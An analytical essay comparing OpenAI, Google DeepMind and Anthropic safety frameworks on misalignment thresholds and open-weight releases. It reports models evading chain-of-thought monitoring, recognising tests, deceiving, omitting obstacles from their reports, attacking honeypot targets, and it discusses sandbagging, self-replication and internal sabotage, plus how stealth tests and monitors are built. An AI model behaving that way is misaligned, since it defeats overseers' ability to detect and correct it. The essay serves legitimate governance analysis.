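A Tier 1 model can reliably complete complex tasks with many steps but falls short of human experts. It deceives only in narrow situations with heavy prompting, and it may subtly underperform when told to. A Tier 2 model is roughly as good as an expert at long, complex tasks. It can also reliably evade detection across various tests, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). A Tier 3 model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. It is stealthy enough that monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out an attempt to evade human control.

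OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and doesn't attach particular safeguards to any of them. Even a Tier 3 finding would not automatically prevent a release. Instead, OpenAI's general rule is that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level until further safeguards have sufficiently minimized it.

OpenAI's safeguards are supposed to take account of "the model's release and distribution strategy". Publishing weights is a way of distributing a model, so this is the closest OpenAI comes to connecting loss of control with open weights. However, OpenAI does not say what should follow if the plan is to publish the weights.

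OpenAI also commits to documenting why the remaining risk is acceptable and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. For a published model, one obvious condition is that someone retrains it to behave differently. The newer document also sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does, since it counts a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A published model could therefore pose an unacceptable risk under the newer document even if the potential harm fell far short of what the Preparedness Framework defines as severe.

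The security section provides less basis for blocking the publication of weights. In it, OpenAI promises encryption, monitoring and access controls for "unreleased model weights". If these duties apply only to unreleased weights, publishing a model does not breach them. The Preparedness Framework does not limit its security rule in this way, and OpenAI says its practices can go beyond legal requirements, so the framework's stricter rule might still apply. But the newer wording supports the argument that the duty to guard weights ends when OpenAI chooses to release them.

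Taken literally, the definition of loss of control describes every published model, since OpenAI can't modify or shut down copies on other people's computers. But a weak model is not very dangerous even if nobody can recall it, and whoever runs a copy can usually switch it off. The definition matters most for capable models that might resist being switched off.

### What delayed OpenAI's models in 2026

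OpenAI paused or held back models several times in 2026. These models were all closed, but the decisions show which findings make the company stop.

OpenAI traced the July break-in at Hugging Face to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. It promised to take its review to the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee under the Preparedness Framework. The framework provided a procedure for handling the incident, but a real attack prompted the response, rather than a test result.

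A threshold played a much clearer part in August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused work on the model, strengthened the protection of its weights, and began monitoring all agentic uses of Astra for risky or misaligned actions. OpenAI's response to a cybersecurity finding thus included safeguards against misalignment.

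Version 2 has a stricter rule for this situation, which requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August it paused some work on Astra and let other work continue under new controls, then declared the model Critical on September 1 without having published an update. OpenAI could argue that the August controls were the missing specification. Even so, the episode is a reason for caution about the security rule for High models, since OpenAI might interpret that rule just as flexibly if it wanted to publish weights.

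The training pause went further than the threshold required. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It paused its largest planned run for longer while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs. OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra's cyber capabilities as reasons. It restarted the large run on August 28, after introducing new safety and security requirements.

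When OpenAI judged Astra safe enough to release, it considered whether people might misuse the model to cause severe cyber harm and whether the model might cause such harm by taking unauthorized actions itself. To test for unauthorized actions, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face incident and added "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In another test, where an automatic reviewer rejected one of the model's actions, Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

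These results about propensity are encouraging, but they would be more convincing if Astra could not tell it was being tested. thezvi considers GPT-6 Astra highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without showing it in its written reasoning. As a further safeguard, OpenAI deployed Astra with classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop activity that looks unauthorized. In ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before the task continues, while a task run through the API stops. These safeguards do not come with downloaded weights, so OpenAI's case for releasing Astra does not extend to publishing its weights.

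GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a misalignment finding that stopped a release. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying the model had done poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models, and was more inclined to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was dissatisfied with the model's record of "staying within scope and authorization" and with how it told users about its work.

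Deception is one of OpenAI's examples of undermining safeguards, but neither explanation refers to that category or to a threshold. OpenAI later said that it holds back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It would be very strange for OpenAI to publish the weights of a model it will not offer on its own servers, where it can monitor use and withdraw access. Poor alignment results can therefore block an open-weight release in practice. Without a written threshold, though, outsiders cannot tell how bad the results must be, and OpenAI could decide differently next time. Jackson gives the company credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

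GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17. In passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI increased its monitoring and checked the model's alignment. thezvi praises OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached High in self-improvement, but doubts that the extra steps would be enough if it mattered most. Evading a monitor in some tests falls short of the reliable evasion in OpenAI's Tier 2, but the result is relevant to Undermining Safeguards. OpenAI released the model with more protection instead of holding it back.

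The next day OpenAI described how it now reviews models before they move from research to internal use and then to public release. It trains frontier models without live internet access and relies more on alignment and system-level controls as the models gain wider access. At each stage it asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. An open-weight release would have trouble passing this review, because it gives a model the widest access with the fewest protections. OpenAI says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, so it is unclear how often the group does.

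### The unpublished rewrite

OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, but it has not yet published the new version. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company is rewriting it because models are approaching or crossing the existing thresholds. OpenAI said its new safety measures were part of a wider tightening of standards and not solely a response to the break-in.

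OpenAI's safety news page, *Safety*, lists no new framework from October 7 to November 9, though it does list a revised description of how models should behave and an account of how OpenAI detects misalignment. Version 2 therefore still applies. OpenAI has not said how the rewrite will treat open weights or whether any Research Categories will become tracked.

In August, OpenAI said it would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. If the new framework requires monitoring for every frontier model, OpenAI won't be able to publish the weights of any frontier model without breaking its own rule. OpenAI might instead let strong alignment make up for weaker monitoring. It says it wants future models to be so well aligned that its misalignment monitors never need to intervene. For an open-weight release, it would also need evidence that the model stays aligned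 when other people retrain it.

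## Google DeepMind: from instrumental-reasoning levels to a stealth and situational-awareness threshold

Google DeepMind has had thresholds for deceptive alignment since February 2025, but until April 2026 it had no rule linking them to release decisions. Now, if a model is good enough at getting around oversight, the company must meet conditions on both deployment and security before releasing it. It could still publish such a model's weights, most likely by judging that the model has no dangerous tendencies and that the benefits of openness outweigh the risks.

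### The two instrumental-reasoning levels

The first version of the Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included autonomy as a risk domain. Google DeepMind removed it in version 2.0, explaining that a new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk. The company judged that the risk of people misusing an autonomous model called for only fairly basic security and no heightened deployment safeguards. It has not brought the domain back, although its models can now work alone for much longer, and no threshold in the framework covers that ability by itself. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, as saying that the company's teams have seen Gemini 4 Carbon, a model from October 2026, "run for days" on complex engineering tasks.

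In version 2.0 Google DeepMind defined deceptive alignment as the risk of AI systems purposefully undermining human control, and gave no opinion on how likely it was. It set two levels:

- **Instrumental Reasoning Level 1:** the model has enough situational awareness (it can work out and use relevant details of the setting it runs in) and enough stealth (it can circumvent basic oversight) that, without additional safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".
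- **Instrumental Reasoning Level 2:** the model has enough of both abilities that Google DeepMind cannot detect or rule out this risk even while monitoring the model's outputs, including the reasoning it writes down.

Google DeepMind's response to Level 1 was an automated monitor that would check the model's chain of thought in high-stakes deployments for reasoning aimed at undermining control. Google DeepMind believed this would be effective. It had no safeguard for Level 2, where research was still in progress.

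The company also outlined the safety cases that developers should write, which would have to argue that a model was safe to deploy even if it was trying to undermine human control. A developer could show that the model was below Level 1 and so could not do much damage, or that a monitor would catch it. The monitor would first have to pass a "control evaluation", in which a red team tests whether it catches malicious behaviour. Once no monitor could pass, the model had reached Level 2.

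Applied strictly, this approach would have ruled out publishing the weights of any model at Level 1, because the developer could no longer argue that the model was incapable, and people who download weights may run them without a monitor. But Google DeepMind said only that it expected its approach to take the form of these safety cases in future. It did not make them a condition of release, and it recommended no security level for models at either threshold. The closest provision to a block was a general statement that the company might pause deployment or further development if the available safeguards were not good enough. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 omit this statement.

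In version 3.0, from September 2025, Google DeepMind called the instrumental-reasoning levels exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and it attached no risk-acceptance criteria or security measures to them. It also narrowed its response to models at Level 1, making monitoring "one possible mitigation" that it might apply in high-stakes internal deployments. The levels therefore could not decide any release, open or closed. Google DeepMind could have found that a model was at Level 2, where nobody can tell whether it is undermining control, and published the weights without breaking any rule about misalignment.

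### The threshold that replaced them

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind turned Level 1 into the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level. The definition is almost identical, but the company now has to meet conditions before releasing a model that reaches this level. It also ranks the danger lower than before, as significant but not severe.

Google DeepMind explains this ranking by saying that misalignment risks may begin at the stealth level and become severe when models can speed up or automate AI research. This is partly reasonable, because a misaligned model is most dangerous where it has access and trust. But the lower rank also means weaker procedures, because Google DeepMind requires safety cases and sets alert thresholds only for Critical Capability Levels.

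Version 3.1 has no counterpart to Level 2, so a model that becomes able to hide its intentions from a monitor that reads its reasoning does not cross a further threshold. This gap may already matter, because thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Argon, which Google introduced on September 30, 2026, can often defeat chain-of-thought monitoring when it has a motive to, although this hurts its performance on hard tasks. Such a result would have been evidence about Level 2 under version 2.0. Google DeepMind can still consider it when assessing a model's remaining risk under version 3.1, but no stricter rule applies.

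### The two conditions

Google DeepMind can meet the deployment condition by judging either that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk of significant harm to an acceptable level or that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for a material risk of such harm.

Google DeepMind can meet the security condition by judging that its protection of the weights is adequate, for example because it matches the protection others give to similar models. It can also meet the condition by judging that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

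The company lists the conditions without an "and" or an "or" between them, but it seems to require both. It notes that the deployment condition is "required only for external deployment and high-risk internal deployment, not further development", which would be pointless if meeting the security condition were always enough. If the conditions were alternatives, Google DeepMind could also give the public access to a stealthy model with no safeguards on its behaviour, as long as nobody could steal the weights. In version 3.0 the company introduced its acceptance criteria for other risks with "if, for example", and in version 3.1 it dropped "for example", which also supports the stricter reading.

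The exception for open release therefore satisfies only the security condition. Even if Google DeepMind judged openness to be worth the risk, it would still have to show that the model is acceptably safe to deploy.

The exception also settles a question that OpenAI leaves open, because it implies that a duty to guard weights still applies when the developer chooses to publish them. Google DeepMind defines security mitigations as protection against unauthorized actors, so it could argue that the duty does not cover a voluntary release, but then it would not need the exception.

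Google DeepMind has broadened this exception. In version 2.0, the company treated expected benefits as a reason to adjust the security it recommended for misuse and AI research capabilities. In version 3.0 it wrote the exception into its acceptance criteria for those risks, and in version 3.1 it extended the exception to the stealth level. It has never explained how to weigh the benefits against the risks, which benefits count, or whether it would publish its reasoning.

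Another developer's open release could help Google DeepMind meet the security condition, because matching the protection given to a similar model would then be easy. It would help less with the deployment condition. For misuse, the company lists the capabilities and safeguards of other public models among the factors it may consider. For the stealth level, it lists the effectiveness of safeguards, the model's propensities and the severity of related events. These are only examples, so the company could still consider other public models, but a competitor's model would be weak evidence that its own model is well behaved.

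### Whether publishing weights counts as external deployment

The deployment condition applies to an open-weight release only if publishing weights counts as external deployment. Google DeepMind's glossary defines external deployments as "model releases to entities outside of Google", from small private trials to general public releases. The entry does not mention weights, but the definition is broad enough to include them, since people who download the weights are outside Google and the company itself uses the word "release" for publishing weights.

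The definition of a frontier model may exclude more open-weight releases than the definition of deployment does. The framework covers models whose general reasoning and agentic capabilities are close to or exceed those of Google's other models. A small model, such as one from the open-weight Gemma family, could fall well short. Google DeepMind says it may check whether models behind the frontier need a full assessment, but it does not promise to. The stealth conditions would matter most if the company wanted to publish the weights of one of its strongest models.

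### Why a finding about propensity is the likelier route

Google DeepMind's examples of safeguards for models at the stealth level include limiting what a model can access, monitoring it and escalating problems, auditing it, and training it to be aligned. Only the alignment training comes with the weights, and it aims to give the model good propensities. Even if Google DeepMind justified an open release by its safeguards, the argument would therefore mostly be about the model's propensities.

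The other finding is simpler because the company can make it without showing that any safeguard works. It also allows for minor faults, so a model that sometimes exaggerates its progress could pass if it is very unlikely to have the kind of tendency that leads to significant harm. Google DeepMind could add that a published model has fewer chances to do such harm. The scenarios behind its tests involve a model sabotaging code, research or decisions, and a copy that someone uses to plan meals has little to sabotage. The company's instructions for the stealth level reflect this view, since they require extra safeguards only for internal deployments whose risk would otherwise be unacceptable.

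Google DeepMind does not say what evidence would justify the finding. Behavioural tests are the obvious starting point, but a model reaches the stealth level partly because it can work out what setting it is in, so it may well recognise a test. Good behaviour would mean more if the testers also had evidence that the model believed it was in real use.

The model's written reasoning is another source of evidence. Google DeepMind rated 99.98% of the model's reasoning transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about its output in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). With minor exceptions, only the length of the reasoning affected the training rewards, not its content, so training gave the model little incentive to write reasoning that only looked innocent. This would be useful evidence for a claim about propensity, but weaker for a model like Argon, which can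 often hide its intentions from a monitor.

Once weights are published, other people can also retrain them. Google DeepMind's glossary treats versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Taken literally, that includes a stranger's fine-tuned copy, although the company was presumably thinking of its own versions. The company also says that its risk assessments may consider how likely someone is to deactivate or subvert its safeguards. A convincing finding would therefore include tests of copies fine-tuned in the ways ordinary users fine-tune models. Google DeepMind might reasonably treat deliberate retraining for deception as a misuse problem, but not accidental damage from fine-tuning.

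Google DeepMind promises to periodically assess the misalignment risk from any model at the stealth level. It could do little about a worrying result once the weights were public, so the original finding would have to be strong enough to remain valid after release.

### The thresholds for machine-learning research

Google DeepMind puts the stealth level in the same domain as two Critical Capability Levels for machine-learning research and development. Its conditions for those two levels are stricter in several respects.

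| | Stealth and Situational Awareness | Acceleration level 1 | Automation level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do or has done | Evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out a significant loss of control | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost |
| Recommended security | No particular level | Level 3 | Level 4 |
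| Deployment condition | Acceptable remaining risk, or a finding that harmful propensities are very unlikely | Acceptable remaining risk, supported by a safety case | Acceptable remaining risk, supported by a safety case |
| Exception for open release | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 3 may include measures that stop anyone acting alone from accessing the weights. Level 4 may also include isolating the weights and protecting the data centre more strongly.

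At these levels, a model's good propensities are one consideration in judging whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough, but they cannot satisfy the deployment condition by themselves. An open-weight release would therefore need a safety case showing that the risk would still be acceptable once anyone could download the model and few safeguards remained.

Google DeepMind's reasons for the security levels also make its exception hard to use. The company warns that unrestricted access to a model at the automation level could let someone quickly reach much more powerful capabilities, and that this could be catastrophic. Publishing the weights would give everyone that access. The text permits the company to weigh the benefits, but it could hardly publish such a model without first changing its mind about the danger.

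The acceleration level leaves more room for publishing weights. Google DeepMind expects models built into a company's workflows to contribute more to the speed-up than the weights alone, so it does not recommend more expensive security. It could use the same argument in favour of publishing. It also judges whether a model has reached the level partly from its own research progress, so a sudden improvement inside Google could affect the release of a model whose test scores had not changed.

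### Tests of stealth and situational awareness

For the stealth level, Google DeepMind draws on tests that Phuong and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), five for stealth and eleven for situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model works as a customer-support agent and could resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In one situational-awareness test, the model can finish the task only if it notices and changes a setting that limits how much it can write at a time.

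Phuong and colleagues argue that successful scheming, or covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend, requires both stealth and situational awareness. They conclude that a model that fails the tests of these abilities is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming. The models they examined passed two of the stealth tests and three of the situational-awareness tests.

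Gemini 3 Pro did no better in November 2025, passing one of four stealth tests and three of the eleven awareness tests, with 50 attempts at the tests. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached neither instrumental-reasoning level. It ran the tests on a similar earlier version and expected the final version to perform much the same. It approved the model for deployment because the model had reached none of the framework's Critical Capability Levels.

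Outside testers found that the same model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter deceptive behaviour, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. That was a reasonable answer for Gemini 3 Pro, but it would not work for a model at the stealth level, which by definition has those abilities. If outside testers found a similar propensity in such a model, Google DeepMind would find it much harder to claim that harmful propensities were very unlikely.

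Google DeepMind has no threshold for sandbagging, which it treats as a possible flaw in its tests. When it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it ran automated checks for sandbagging in every risk domain. Staff also read transcripts from the machine-learning research and misalignment tests. They found several in which the model identified its environment as artificial, but none in which it deliberately underperformed.

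Google DeepMind's February model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), reports that the model succeeded almost every time on three situational-awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its results on the other awareness tests were uneven, and its stealth was about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's, so it stayed below the alert threshold.

The new threshold was slow to appear in the company's reporting. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) came out in May, a month after version 3.1 of the framework, but covers only Critical Capability Levels and relies on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August, the company's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) stated that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached any Tracked Capability Level either.

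Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), also from August, gives the clearest result under the new rule. The model was stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro on situational awareness and similar on stealth. It could tell when it was in a testing environment but could not get past the restrictions there, and the company concluded that it had not reached the stealth level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relies on this assessment because the company found no material increase in the relevant capabilities.

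These results suggest that Gemini models have stayed below the threshold because they are not stealthy enough to reach it. The framework treats a model that recognises tests but cannot yet evade oversight as safe enough. If the next model can do both, Google DeepMind will have to judge its propensities from weaker evidence, because the model may recognise the tests.

Argon may be closer to that point. thezvi reports that it is much more aware of evaluations than earlier Gemini models, though the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its behaviour. He also reports that, according to its safety summary, various thresholds cannot be ruled out. When Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro, its policy was to apply safeguards whenever it could not rule out that a model had reached a Critical Capability Level. If it takes the same approach to the stealth level, a model for which it cannot rule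 out that level would have to meet both conditions, even for a closed release.

Google restricted Argon for a different reason. It first gave access only to trusted cybersecurity partners because of the model's advanced cyber capabilities, as The Indian Express reported in *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*. Google later widened access, and it began releasing Carbon in the same way. Hindustan Times lists chain-of-thought monitoring among the safeguards on both models.

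### Criticism of version 3.1

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a staff member at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the Tracked Capability Levels because they make the company manage risks before they become severe. But it criticises the definition of the stealth level as vague and says the framework does not identify the tests that would determine whether a model has reached it. The post considers the stealth level arguably the most important of the tracked levels to get right.

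The model cards partly answer this criticism by showing that Google DeepMind measures stealth and situational awareness separately and compares each new model with earlier ones. However, the cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash do not state how many tests a model would have to pass, so outsiders can see that situational awareness is improving but not how much more stealth would trigger the conditions.

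The vague definition could also favour caution. If Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" a significant loss of control, it has to treat the model as having reached the level, so uncertainty should count against the model. But the company decides how much doubt is enough to trigger the level, and a clearer test would make that decision easier to check.

The GovAI post also criticizes the new section on governance for lacking detail. Google DeepMind writes there that it has allocated responsibilities and has procedures for escalating concerns, but it does not say who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. In version 2.0, the company named three internal councils, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence, that might approve its response when a model reached an alert threshold. In version 3.1, it refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

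Before publishing the weights of a stealthy model, someone at Google would have to judge that the model was very unlikely to have harmful propensities and that the benefits of releasing it outweighed the risks. The framework does not require an outside reviewer to check either judgement. Google DeepMind says it aims to inform governments about dangerous models, but this aim covers models at a Critical Capability Level and does not extend to a model that has reached only the stealth level.

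## Anthropic: thresholds for autonomy, automated research and sabotage

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so publication has stayed hypothetical. Its first policy, from September 2023, would probably have ruled out publishing the weights of a model that could copy itself and survive without help. Anthropic dropped that rule a year later, and since then its thresholds for misalignment have centred on what a model might do inside the company. Under the current policy, the strongest obstacle to publishing a Claude model's weights is the risk that people would use the model to make chemical or biological weapons.

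### Autonomous replication as a trigger

In version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate by itself. The threshold for replication was a 50% success rate across tasks that tested the basic abilities a model would need to gather resources and survive in the real world while nobody tried to stop it.

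Anthropic counted toward a model's level whatever the model could do after extra training and tooling worth less than 1% of its total training cost. It reasoned that people could almost certainly remove safety training within that budget, so a model's refusals should not affect its level. Anthropic had stolen weights in mind, but the test applies equally well to published weights.

A model that reached ASL-3 through autonomy alone had to meet the same requirements as one that could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic could deploy such a model only if experts tried and failed to get help with causing a catastrophe from it, using every kind of access that Anthropic planned to offer. Anthropic counted releasing the weights as one kind of access, and warned that passing the test might then be "difficult or impossible" because fine-tuning can remove safeguards so easily.

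Those tests were about misuse, so a model that could replicate itself but knew little about weapons might have passed them even with public weights. Other ASL-3 requirements would have been harder to meet. Anthropic had to detect attempted misuse automatically, ensure that inputs and outputs were kept for at least 30 days, and be able to restrict access in an extreme emergency. It could not do any of this for copies on other people's computers. Read strictly, version 1.0 would have required Anthropic to keep the weights of a self-replicating model on its own servers.

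Anthropic did not expect an ASL-3 model to escape by itself or to survive for long if it did. The company saw a small risk that a malicious or careless thief would run the model, and that later improvements would let that copy survive and spread. Publishing the weights would make this more likely because many more people would have copies.

Anthropic measured the risk against search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' language models out of the comparison to avoid a race to the bottom, so competitors' models could not lower its standards. It allowed itself to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

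### From trigger to checkpoint

In October 2024 Anthropic turned the replication threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparations, but stronger safeguards would no longer be automatic. In the changelog, Anthropic explains that it had wanted some threshold in place while it came to understand the threats better. It had since concluded that replication at the level it first chose did not call for ASL-3 safeguards.

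This fits what Anthropic wrote in 2023 about how poorly such a model would survive. But it is a reason to raise the threshold, and Anthropic did not set a higher one for replication. In version 2.0, Anthropic gives autonomous replication as an example of an ability that "may warrant similar attention" to automated research.

The new checkpoint was the ability to carry out a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours each. By the time a model reached it, Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so. It would also publish an update on its progress and start testing for the full research threshold. Publishing the weights of a model at the checkpoint would have been hard to reconcile with the security goal, but Anthropic had only said it aimed to meet that goal.

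### The research thresholds and the affirmative case

Anthropic added the research threshold because a model that greatly sped up AI development might bring advances faster than the company could evaluate them. It also thought this ability might be an early sign that models could automate research in other fields. At first a model could cross the threshold in either of two ways, and in March 2025 Anthropic made them separate levels:

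- **AI R&D-4:** the model can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works only remotely.
- **AI R&D-5:** the model can dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling, a measure of progress that combines computing power with better algorithms.

In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic required two things at AI R&D-4: its ASL-3 Security Standard and an "affirmative case" about misalignment. The security standard had to protect the weights from most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. For the affirmative case, Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level, using evidence about the model's capabilities, its alignment, and safeguards such as monitoring. At AI R&D-5, security also had to stop state-level attackers from stealing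 the weights, and Anthropic expected to require another affirmative case.

The affirmative case is the closest Anthropic has come since 2023 to making release depend on misalignment risk. Nothing in the requirement limited it to internal use. To publish the weights of a model at AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have had to make this case without relying on monitoring.

A footnote in version 2.2 also repeats the 2023 warning about released weights, but it belongs to the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Anthropic required that standard at its first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not at AI R&D-4. A model that reached AI R&D-4 but not the weapons threshold would therefore not have had to pass the tests the footnote describes.

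It would still have needed ASL-3 security. If Anthropic could not provide that or an equally good interim measure, it was supposed to delete the weights. Publishing weights would be odd under a policy that calls for deleting them when they are not safe from theft. But the standard is about theft, so Anthropic could have argued, as OpenAI still can, that it did not cover a voluntary release.

### The note on internal sabotage

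Anthropic cast doubt on the purpose of that security rule in the same version. It had decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. It justified this by describing how it expected harm to arise at each threshold.

For weapons, the danger was that large numbers of people would gain access to a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's refusals, than through theft. For AI R&D-4, the danger came from AI systems "engaging in autonomous internal sabotage" and generally did not depend on theft.

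Publishing a model that had crossed the weapons threshold would give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, which is what Anthropic feared. Publishing a model at AI R&D-4, however, would hardly affect whether the copy working inside Anthropic tampers with its successor's training, so a threshold built around internal sabotage gives little direct reason to keep weights closed.

An indirect reason may be that other AI companies could download the model and use it in their own research with less supervision. Anthropic's word "generally" allows for such cases, but the changelog does not discuss them. The resulting rule was rather awkward, because the requirement most likely to block publication at AI R&D-4 was security against theft, which Anthropic itself considered mostly irrelevant.

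### A threshold that became hard to rule out

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but said that confidently ruling out the threshold was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it now published the one for Opus 4.6. The report was close to the affirmative case that Anthropic would have had to make if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold.

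Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the new version's single research threshold matches Anthropic's earlier interpretation of AI R&D-5, and that Anthropic no longer commits to an affirmative case. The timing looks bad, but the sabotage reports count in Anthropic's favour, since a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny of this risk would not have volunteered them.

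Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Models had entered a "zone of ambiguity" in which it could not show whether they were above or below a threshold. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards it had planned for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. As an example, it cited RAND's view that security able to stop the most capable states is not currently possible.

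### What version 3.4 asks for

In version 3.4, apparently still in force in December 2026, Anthropic sets out four thresholds. For each, it gives its own plan and a non-binding recommendation for the industry. Under each recommendation, a developer should be able to make a "strong argument".

| Threshold | Does the recommended argument cover theft of weights? | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
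| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Yes, by individuals and small teams | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Yes, by well-resourced groups | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses |
| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | No, only sabotage by the AI systems | Describe the models' abilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk in its Risk Reports |
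| Automated research in key fields | Yes, by anyone up to leading states | Pursue security research, log and analyse its AI development, assess alignment, and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports |

The row on misaligned systems deals most directly with deceptive alignment, and it is the only row that leaves out theft. In version 3.0 Anthropic called it "high-stakes sabotage opportunities". The threshold applies to models that people rely on heavily and give extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Such a model crosses the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

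The threshold depends partly on how a model is used, so a copy that helps to train new Claude models could be above it while an identical copy that sorts someone's holiday photos is below it. Anthropic expects that the risk may later apply to governments and other high-stakes settings. If a ministry downloaded published weights and came to depend on the model, the model could cross the threshold without Anthropic knowing, and the policy does not address this.

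The threshold for automated research has had a more exact definition since July 2026. A model crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress accelerates to at least double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. In that case, automation must also plausibly have caused much of the increase, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

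Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (nine times nine). Anthropic clarified in July that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI.

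At this threshold, the recommended argument would clearly rule out publication. A developer would have to show that nobody, including teams backed by leading states, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. The developer would also have to show that its models have not picked up dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

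Anthropic has no threshold for sandbagging, but it takes the possibility into account when weighing evidence. In 2023 it expected that a misaligned model at ASL-4 might be aware enough to conceal its abilities in some tests. It now wants anyone assessing models that can automate research to consider that AI systems may have manipulated much of the key evidence. Its outside reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous capabilities and tendencies can mislead. Suspected sandbagging would make it harder to write a strong argument that a model is safe, but it would not otherwise affect the model's release.

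### What would bind Anthropic if it wanted to publish weights

Version 3.4 has no clause on publishing Anthropic's own weights and drops the warnings from versions 1.0 and 2.2. The recommendations refer to harm through "product surfaces" or theft, and downloading published weights arguably involves neither. Anthropic presumably saw no need to cover a kind of release it does not offer. The omission hardly amounts to permission to publish, since the reasons for guarding against theft also apply to free downloads.

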